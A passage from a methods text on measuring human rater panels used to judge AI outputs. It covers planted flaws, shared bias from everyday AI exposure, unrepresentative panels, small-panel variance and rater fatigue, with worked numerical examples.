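A developer can instead plant flaws in some programs and measure how many the assisted raters find. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so this method tends to overstate the raters' ability. Experts can also check the flaws that an AI reports, since confirming a specific error is often easier than finding it. If the work also involves a moral choice, such as whether a program's use of private data is acceptable, experts can establish what the program does, and the developer can then ask an ordinary protected panel, in plain language,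 to make that choice.

### How the panel can be wrong

The standard error of 1.4 points covers chance differences between items. It doesn't include any errors the panel members share, which the correction would carry into the final result.

One such error comes from background exposure to AI, which supervision doesn't remove. Suppose 50% of the drafts would have seemed acceptable to people with no exposure to chatbots, everyday AI use has raised this to 56%, and copying during the task raises the pool's figure to 62%. The correction removes the 6 points that come from copying and leaves the other 6. Even a gap of zero between the panel and the pool wouldn't show that AI had no influence, since it might have influenced both equally. Recruiting both light and heavy AI users into the panel and comparing their answers gives some idea of the remaining error.

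An unrepresentative panel causes a similar error. Suppose again that 40% of younger people and 70% of older people prefer the kind lie. If the public is split evenly between the two age groups, 55% of the public prefers it. But if 80% of the people who can attend supervised sessions are older, the panel's figure will be 64%, and the correction will move the pool's figure to 64% too. Weighting the panel by age fixes the error in this example, but it can't correct for differences that weren't measured.

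In Aquilina and colleagues' study of distress in Reddit posts, who judged a post had a modest effect on the verdict. Compared with outsiders who didn't know which community a post came from, members who did know had 1.18 times the odds of agreeing with that community's usual verdict. If outsiders agreed 70% of the time, members would agree about 73% of the time. The effect varied between communities, and the study doesn't separate the effect of membership from that of knowing the source. The difference could be larger for questions that divide groups more sharply.

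The variance formula also understates the error of a small panel, because it accounts for the number of items but not the number of people judging them. Suppose panel members' personal rates of saying yes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If five people judge 100 drafts each, the standard error rises from 1.4 points to about 4.7, which is worse than the table's figure for the panel alone. If 50 people judge ten drafts each, it rises only to about 2.0. A developer should therefore hire many people for short sessions, even though recruiting and briefing them costs more.

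Short sessions also limit fatigue. If tired panel members answered at random on a tenth of the drafts, S_d would rise from 0.30 to about 0.36 and the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.7. A tired member who always chose the first option would distort the results more, because that error doesn't average out. Randomising the order of the options and comparing early answers with late ones would reveal both habits.

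The developer can test the panel by recruiting two smaller ones through different routes, such as a local office and live video, and giving both a random sample of the same items. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, the correction depends on who is on the panel, and the developer should report the range between the two results instead of a single corrected figure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the correction is reliable, because both panels may have absorbed the same opinions from the same chatbots.
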